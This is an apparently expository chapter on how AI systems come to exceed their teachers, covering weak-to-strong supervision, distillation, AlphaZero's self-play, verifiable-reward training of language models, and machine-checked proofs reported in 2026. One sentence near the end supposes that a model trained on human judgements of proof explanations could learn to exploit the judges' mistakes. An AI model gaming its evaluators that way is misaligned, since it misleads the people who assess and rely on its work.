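A student can only inherit mistakes that it is able to represent, which is why the crude learner in the mushroom example escaped the volunteers' mistake about dusk. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into a general rule for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the simplest case, the student learns the closest match to the supervisor's labels that it can express. The supervisor's error then splits in two:

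supervisor's error = part the student can express + part it filters out

student's error = part it can express + A

All errors here are average squared errors, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student has a lower error than its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error it filters out is larger than A.

If A is zero, the filtered part equals the disagreement between supervisor and student. For example, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the student differs from it by 3, the student's error is 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes an earlier result of this kind for a wider class of students, under which the student's error in this example would be at most 2. Under these assumptions, one can measure how much the student has improved on its supervisor without knowing any true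 answers.

Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result, for example, if A were 2 and the supervisor's error consisted of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. A student that filters out the large part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that filters out the small part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

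When A is unknown, unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to choose, however much of it there is. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the true labels. The supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are the same in both, but the first supervisor helps its student in one situation and harms it in the other. A few true labels can settle the choice, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is. The theory does not cover ordinary training of a whole neural network, which isn't linear in the labels.

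Filtering can also discard useful information. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a similar linear student and finds that it copies the teacher's errors one for one in whatever it learns and suppresses them elsewhere. But if the teacher can't represent part of the truth, its labels contain no trace of that part. Training on them makes the student discard information that it could have learned from better labels, which limits its capability. A large pretrained model can exceed this limit only by keeping what it already knew.

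### The best teacher for a given student

The strongest language model is not always the best teacher, even when all its answers are correct. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers kept only the questions that all nine answered correctly, then trained student models of three sizes on each teacher's worked solutions. Teachers with higher test scores did not consistently produce better students.

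They then collected correct solutions from 30 models and trained each student on the ones they estimated would be easiest for it to absorb. The estimate combined the probability the student assigned to the wording with how the solution related to the question inside the network. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.3 over six tasks, compared with 56.8 for the best rival selection method and 31.5 for selecting by probability alone.

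Training can also work better when it targets the skills a student lacks. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a standard set of mathematics problems. More training on the same set raised its score only from 44.0% to 44.8%. A stronger model then listed the skills missing from the student's failed attempts, and the researchers gave more weight to problems that used those skills. The score rose to 51.5%, largely with problems that had taught the student almost nothing before.

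### Distillation and the shrinking value of a teacher

A student can also overtake a teacher whose answers it trains on directly. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) worked with models made of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. They copied a model and had the copy use more experts at a time. The copy was worse at first because the extra experts had never worked together, so the researchers trained it to match the original. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made it better than the original.

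Finally, they used the improved copy to teach the original, which still used only a few experts at a time. After training, the students often scored higher than their teachers. Across four models, scores in a subject rose by up to 22.2 points, and the gains were up to 6.5 points larger than those from reinforcement learning alone.

The last step did not ask the student merely to match the teacher. It pushed the student further in the direction in which the teacher differed from the original model, which may be why some students ended up ahead. For a fixed question, the ideal result of this training is

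P_student ∝ P_original × (P_teacher / P_original)^λ.

At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher. If the original model answers a question correctly 50% of the time and the teacher 70%, a student with λ = 1.5 is right 78% of the time. The same formula exaggerates a teacher's mistakes: if the teacher is right only 30% of the time on another question, the student falls from 50% to 22%. The method therefore needs a teacher that has mostly improved on the original model, which the checked answers had ensured here.

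A fixed teacher becomes less useful as its student improves. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy text from images exactly, including misspelled words, which such models tend to correct. As a student learned by reinforcement learning, its recall of the misspelled words rose from 7% to 98%. At each stage, the researchers checked whether a fixed teacher would have pushed the student towards the right text or away from it. Helpful pushes outnumbered harmful ones by 12.6 to 1 at the start, but by the end harmful pushes outnumbered helpful ones by almost 9 to 1.

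When a student already gets nearly everything right, the same teacher has few mistakes left to correct and can spoil many right answers. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced the teacher's influence as the student's reward rose, and removed it wherever the student had already produced a nearly perfect copy. On a separate test, recall was 51.5% without the teacher, 55.5% with constant teaching and 59.9% with fading teaching. A second student did worse with constant teaching (41.7%) than with none (52.6%), and best with fading teaching (56.4%).

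### Was the signal ever weak?

Burns and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their experiment. Their student models had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text, which very likely included science questions like those in one of the tasks. The full teaching signal was that text plus the labels, and only the labels were weak. On this view, the experiment shows *elicitation*, bringing out an ability a model already has instead of giving it a new one.

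Much of the evidence supports this. PGR compares the student with the same model trained on true answers, so a high PGR doesn't show whether the student could exceed that level. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as with full training. The label-free results also support it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that label-free training works because the pretrained model serves as a prior, a starting judgement about which answers are plausible. By that account, the whole process is partly supervised, since pretraining supplied the knowledge.

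The objection is right that most of the ability came from earlier training, but a learner can still surpass its supervisor. The volunteers' labels taught the botanist no botany, but they didn't limit her to the volunteers' level. The objection does mean that these experiments aren't evidence that weak labels can create knowledge that earlier training didn't supply. Researchers have a similar dispute over reinforcement learning.

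To address the worry about human text, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures by a method called DINO, and its supervisor was AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. The student classified images far better than AlexNet without ever seeing a true class label, so it could not have simply memorised the right labels in pretraining. People still play a part in the process, because, as *Position* (2026) points out, human supervision also enters such systems through the choice of data and training objective. For example, a photographer who puts a dog in the middle of the frame has already marked it as something to notice.

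The blog test is a stronger reply, because the model brought out an ability to tell men's writing from women's that was better than that of the people tested. Text by men and women can contain differences even if no one is good at spotting them, much as Brahe's records contained ellipses that he never saw. Even so, the model might have read some of those blogs in pretraining, along with details about who wrote them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not check this, because the developer has not released the training data.

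They could rule out such an overlap when they used their method on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained one reward model on labels Claude had generated and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. However, the scores came from another reward model, so they measure how highly that model rated each assistant's answers, not how often the answers were right.

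## Learning from results that can be checked

The weak labels in these experiments worked mainly by pointing to something the student already knew. A learner can also use checked results to discover something nobody knew beforehand, because success is often easier to recognise than to achieve. A child who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, but finding those factors by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search could take over 400 million divisions, but a teacher who could never finish it can still mark a pupil's answer without error by doing a single multiplication.

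### Generate, check, reinforce

Training on checked results repeats four steps:

1. The learner makes many different attempts at a problem.
2. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. Training makes the learner more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.
4. The developer moves on to harder problems.

The first two steps are Ashby's variety and selection. The third applies what worked to similar problems. Suppose the learner solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, and each round of training doubles its odds of success. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9 after five rounds, a success rate of 78%, even though nobody has shown the learner a solution.

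The loop can't start without an occasional success. If the learner solves a harder kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has only a 1% chance of containing a success. Practice on easier problems can overcome this. If it raises the success rate on the harder kind to one in 20, more than 99% of such batches will contain a success to reinforce.

A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a random guess is correct a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces any bad reasoning that came before it. This matters less over many problems, because good reasoning leads to correct answers more often.

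### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs show that learning from checkable results depends little on human examples. The first, AlphaGo, began by imitating moves from human games and then improved by playing itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 (acolyer, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found rules of thumb for Go that worked well in a program, so the knowledge had to come from game records or self-play.

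AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and no human games. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100 to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It also had a newer network design, so the score doesn't show how much the human games had mattered. riksi (2023) describes a more informative comparison in notes on the AlphaGo Zero paper. A network trained on human games played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it after about 24 hours. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, so it would have scored higher on Samuel's measure of agreement with the masters, even though it was the weaker player.

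*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high p, have led to good positions, or have been tried less often. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it reflects more calculation.

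When the game ends, the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards what happened in the game. The second pulls its first impression towards what the search concluded.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 70% and a quiet move 5%. The search finds that the capture loses a rook three moves later, so it uses 10% of its simulations on the capture and 80% on the quiet move. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those figures. In similar positions, the search will then try the quiet move first and have more time to examine what follows. The player therefore improves without a stronger teacher. Its opponent improves too, since the program plays both sides, so the problems get harder without anyone choosing them.

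Search and imitation alone could go wrong, because a search that relies on bad estimates may reach bad conclusions. The results of finished games correct the estimates. AlphaZero therefore, unlike Samuel's program, didn't need a fixed value for the pieces.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game and then played matches of 100 games, with one minute per move.

| Game | Training time before AlphaZero passed a strong program | Match opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
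|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60–0–40 |

These times are short because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. The network trained on about 1.2 billion chess positions in four hours, far more than a person could see in a lifetime.

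AlphaZero comes closer than Samuel's program to meeting Ashby's challenge, which ruled out winning by looking further ahead. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging which positions were worth examining. People supplied the rules, the board representation, the search procedure and the network design, but no opinions about good play. During training, AlphaZero came to play each of the 12 most common human chess openings without having seen a human game.

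### Verifiable rewards for language models

Developers apply the same loop to language models and call it *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each fail as −0.25. Training then makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

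The teacher doesn't have to know how to reach the answer. But an answer key exists only if someone has already solved the problem or built the problem from its solution. A proof checker removes this requirement. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It can check a proof of an open problem as easily as a proof of a known theorem.

DeepMind used Lean in this way to train AlphaProof. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the developers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system to prove them with reinforcement learning similar to AlphaZero's. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar ones and learned from attempting them. It solved the hardest problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only 5 of the 609 contestants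 solved.

### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Open problems are a stronger test than olympiad questions because they have no human solution to imitate. In May 2026, *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) described an agent in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean checks them. The agent solved 9 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem, according to The Brief (2026). A basic agent that alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

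The larger results later in the year differed in how much people contributed to them. In August, Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function that govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all of these zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

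Jarred Sumner, who prompted Claude, was not a mathematician. He asked it to attempt the full hypothesis and, after 650 ideas had failed, told it to try again. About 60 copies of the model then worked for a day and a half, while Sumner sent little more than encouragement. The proof combined published results by several mathematicians in a way nobody had found before. Two mathematicians at Anthropic and two outside experts examined it, and Claude and another employee wrote a version that passed the check in Lean.

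OpenAI's staff did more to direct the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, including the claim that a flow can reach unlimited speed in this way and the claim that it can't.

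When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the fluid's speed can grow without limit. A second model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

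In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, and thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three were from the group without Lean proofs.

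On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He had been preparing to work on the problem since his student days, and he steered Claude towards a promising approach. The proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long to make the chain, a key choice in the argument.

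He also says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has not mastered some of the mathematics. He hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that it is unclear exactly who did what.

The checking is much better documented. Nobody could establish the hypothesis by examining zeros one at a time, because there are infinitely many. The proof instead has a finite number of steps, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

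Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as defined there. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The main work had taken about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. In tests described in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one checker accepted the result in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

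These proofs show that a system can do something that none of its teachers could. Nobody who wrote the training text, built the models or marked their answers had been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof is not Claude's work alone, but the final steps went beyond what he could do himself. The published accounts don't explain how the companies trained these models, so we can't tell from the proofs how much of the ability came from verifiable rewards and how much from pretraining.

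### How much a pass or fail conveys

Checked results can be perfectly accurate and still convey little information. Turing noted in 1950 that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He gave the example of a child who would be very sore after learning a poem by guessing, if each wrong guess earned a blow.

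The exact amount depends on how predictable the result is. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it did conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail result conveys an average of 1 bit. At 1%, a success conveys 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and convey about 0.01 bits each, so the average is only 0.08 bits.

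| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 98% |

The last column matters for training that compares attempts within a group, because the learner learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same mark. Very easy problems are as uninformative as very hard ones, since H(99%) equals H(1%). Self-play avoids both extremes, because two equal players each win about half of their decisive games.

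The October results give a rough idea of what this could cost on hard problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (pieces of text) and cost $100 to $1,000. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. At that rate, a pass or fail conveys about 0.45 bits on average. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, training on such problems would cost about $220 to $2,200 per bit. In pretraining, a single token conveys 3 bits if the model had given it a probability of one in eight. But many of those bits concern details such as a writer's choice between two synonyms, while a checked result always bears on whether the model did the task.

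Developers can get more information from each attempt by checking its parts separately, as in Ashby's thousand-component problem. For example, the proof checker Lean can identify the step where a proof fails, which is more informative for the learner than a single "fail" for the whole attempt.

A learner can also learn a lot from a few bits of feedback when it already has the rules. The result of a decisive chess game between equal players provides at most 1 bit, yet AlphaZero's own search gave it a training target for every position in the game. These targets added no information in Shannon's sense, but they contained the results of calculations that the network had not yet done.

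### Has the learner exceeded its signal?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that AlphaZero exceeded its teaching signal. The signal included millions of game results, and the rules that decided them also determine perfect play. The proofs in Lean likewise follow from axioms and definitions that people wrote. On this view, the learner extracted what was already there, as Samuel said of his checkers program.

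If the quality of a signal means the information it contains, a learner can't exceed its signal, by the data-processing inequality. But when the signal includes the rules of chess, that limit is perfect play, which is far above any human player. Someone who counts the rules or the physical world as part of the signal can therefore keep the claim that no learner exceeds its signal, but has to give up the conclusion that machines must stay near the level of their teachers.

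If quality means the teacher's skill, AlphaZero exceeded it. AlphaZero also became a better guide to individual moves than the game results it learned from. A result correctly records who won, but it credits all the winner's moves equally, including the blunders. Good moves appear in won games more often than bad ones, so these errors average out over many games.

The sceptic still has a point about goals, because a learner trained only on a verifier's output gets no evidence that the verifier's definition of success is wrong. For example, a program that learned chess with a misprinted rule could become unbeatable at that version of the game.

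### Where checking is hard

Even in mathematics, someone has to make sure that the computer is checking the right claim. In a 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the author of a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted that his first version was more of a sketch. It had stated the wrong thing and proved nothing. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement can be a short task. The formal statement of one major result in that release, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, is nine lines long, while its written proof is 199 pages.

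Other checks are reliable but slow. A forester who breeds oaks for timber may have to wait 80 years to find out which seedlings were best. If she plants 10,000 and marks each one good or bad at the end, she gets at most 10,000 bits of information in 80 years, and more computing power won't shorten the wait. She could judge the saplings after five years instead, but early growth is an imperfect guide to the final timber, and selecting strongly for it may favour trees that merely grow fast when young.

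The range of tasks that are easy to check can grow. As Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writing a formal proof was very tedious until very recently, and now a model can do it in hours. Large areas of mathematics can therefore now be checked automatically in practice. A proof checker like Lean still can't settle whether a bridge is beautiful, because nobody can write down what would count as a proof.

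Mathematicians also want proofs they can understand and reuse, but Lean checks only that a proof is correct. Alpöge released only the code because he considered the written version he produced with Claude unreadable. The rules of a Lean leaderboard for AI systems require solutions to be correct, but don't require them to be readable or reusable. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, but that he doesn't yet understand this one. A developer who wanted to train a model to explain the proof well would need people to judge the explanations, and the model could then learn to exploit their mistakes.

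## Whether reward training adds ability or brings out what was there

Reward training can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of this point, which is that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the model never produces a correct answer. Some researchers conclude that such training creates no ability and only makes rare successes common. If so, pretraining would set the limit of a language model's ability, and training on checked results would only help the model reach it.

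### Success in many attempts

The usual test compares a model after reward training with the same model before it, called the base model. The measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, the chance of solving the problem rises by 78 percentage points with one attempt but by less than one point with 256.

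Researchers don't know p, so they let the model make n attempts and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so pass@3 is about 53%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

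Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves 10% and 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

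### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, typically with k up to 128, 256 or 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

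They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 new competition problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in performance with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, with almost no drop in performance with 256 attempts. When six training algorithms were compared on the same problems, three ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts and three slightly below. The evidence that training reduces ability is therefore stronger for longer training than for reward training in general.

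*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. A group of attempts at such a problem usually contains no success to learn from, and what the model learns from easier problems may make it even less likely to find the solution.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every k. The network was therefore large enough to gain more ability than reward training had given it.

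### Longer training and lucky answers

One reply comes from the developers of ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, who suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject and stopped before real exploration began. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

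Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for both findings. They first taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further with rewards. Practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first but later lowered it, because the network forgot the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that prolonged training helps most in unfamiliar subjects, where a model has little to forget. In subjects it already knows well, losses on easy problems can hide gains on hard ones.

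Language models show the same mixture of gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that during training, some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. A model may still be able to solve such problems, since one that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

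Another reply is that base models reach some right answers by wrong reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if a judge model with 8 billion parameters also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a base model with 32 billion parameters never caught up with its trained version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data had been collected, so it could not have memorised them. The models differed less on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

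Lucky answers can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found. They removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the six hardest that remained. The base model reasoned correctly at least once on five of them, and the trained model on four. Their base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

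### Random rewards

Some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so it can't have taught the models any mathematics. The improvement must have come from what was already in them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed the gains in Qwen models on MATH-500, a popular test, to the models having already seen its problems in pretraining. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards led to consistent improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but not in the LLaMA and OLMo models it examined.

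Memorised answers explain only part of the improvement. On another test, LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, but the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes this to training bringing out what the model could already do, such as setting out a solution in a more standard way. By October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* was using random rewards to find out what a model already knows.

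Memorised test answers can distort the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Reward training can appear to teach mathematics when it only helps the model recall those answers. A base model can also appear better at reasoning than it is, because one of its 256 attempts may recall an answer it has seen. Wen and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their base model did well on the older tests.

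### New combinations of known skills

A cleaner test uses a task that cannot have been in the pretraining text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented one with 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as removing the vowels or reversing the order. Applying both of these to "garden" gives "ndrg". The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did.

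Researchers first taught a model with 8 billion parameters a set of functions separately. They then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions, and tested it on combinations of functions left out of the reward training. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the reward training had used only pairs.

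The results depended on both the training tasks and the training method. Reward training on single functions left accuracy near zero on combinations of three or more. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers on pairs did little better, with accuracy never above 2.6% on combinations of three. *OMEGA* (2025) had already found that models rewarded for separate mathematical skills usually failed to combine them.

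The trained model's lead over the base model grew with more attempts. On combinations of five functions, it rose from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. When the base model failed, it had usually ignored one of the functions or combined them incorrectly, whereas the trained model usually applied the right functions in the right order but made a slip in one of them.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles after practising combining only string functions. A model without those basics failed completely.

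Later work supports the result but narrows the conditions for it. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model that had learned the separate skills before reward training still beat the version without reward training at 512 attempts. When the model had instead memorised examples of the combined task, the version without reward training caught up within 32 attempts. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems into pairs, so that the second needed the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

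In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, the model already had each separate skill, but reward training on chains of three to five parts achieved nothing unless the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. This was probably because it almost never succeeded at first. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with combinations of four string functions. A model trained directly with rewards stayed below 3%, while one that had first learned from examples of combined functions started at about 40% and reached 50%.

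Yuan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training on pairs first, which made success on longer combinations common enough to reinforce. The base model's success rate therefore limits which problems reward training can start with, but it does not determine what the model can learn to solve by training on progressively harder problems.

When a model never succeeds at a task, partial credit can give it information it can learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved, and ordinary reward training made no progress. The researchers then gave credit for each test an answer passed, which improved partial scores but produced almost no complete solutions. When training went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

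### Twenty trained models compared with their bases

Evidence from controlled tasks doesn't show what reward training usually does in practice. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All the base models already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Yang divided each change in accuracy at one attempt into three parts:

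- finishing: giving an answer before the limit on length;
- reliability: being right more often on finished answers;
- reach: solving problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

When length limits were tight, 82% of the change from reward training came from finishing answers within the limit. Base models often closed the gap when given a longer limit. On problems where one group of trained models scored 68% under a tight limit, the base models scored 44% under the same limit and 80% under one 16 times as long. When the base models already had enough length, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

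Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed just five. In most of the others, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts. Two of the five came from a later version of ProRL, but among the 16 models with a stated training length, reach was only weakly related to that length.

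These results support Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary reward training on mathematics, at least for models of this size. They don't contradict the experiments on combining skills, because most of the released models had not been trained on tasks designed to build new combinations. Yang's definition of reach also leaves out problems where the base model never got the answer but hit the length limit at least once. Counting those as unsolved would raise the later ProRL model's reach to 6.7 points.

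### How rare can an ability be?

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. A program that types at random would too, although with 50 keys it would produce a given proof of 1,000 characters only about once in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ tries. If a model counts as having an ability whenever its chance of success is above zero, no training could ever add an ability. AlphaZero would have been able to play champion chess before any training, because a player choosing at random among 30 legal moves makes a given series of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ games.

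A more useful standard is whether someone could get the answer from the base model with reasonable effort. If a verifier can check answers quickly, a success rate of one in 1,000 may be enough, because 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Without a verifier, even a 2% rate helps little, since nobody can tell which of 50 answers is right. Training that raises the rate to 80% is then a large gain in capability, even if the base model might have produced a correct answer in 256 attempts, because it gives people something they could not get before.

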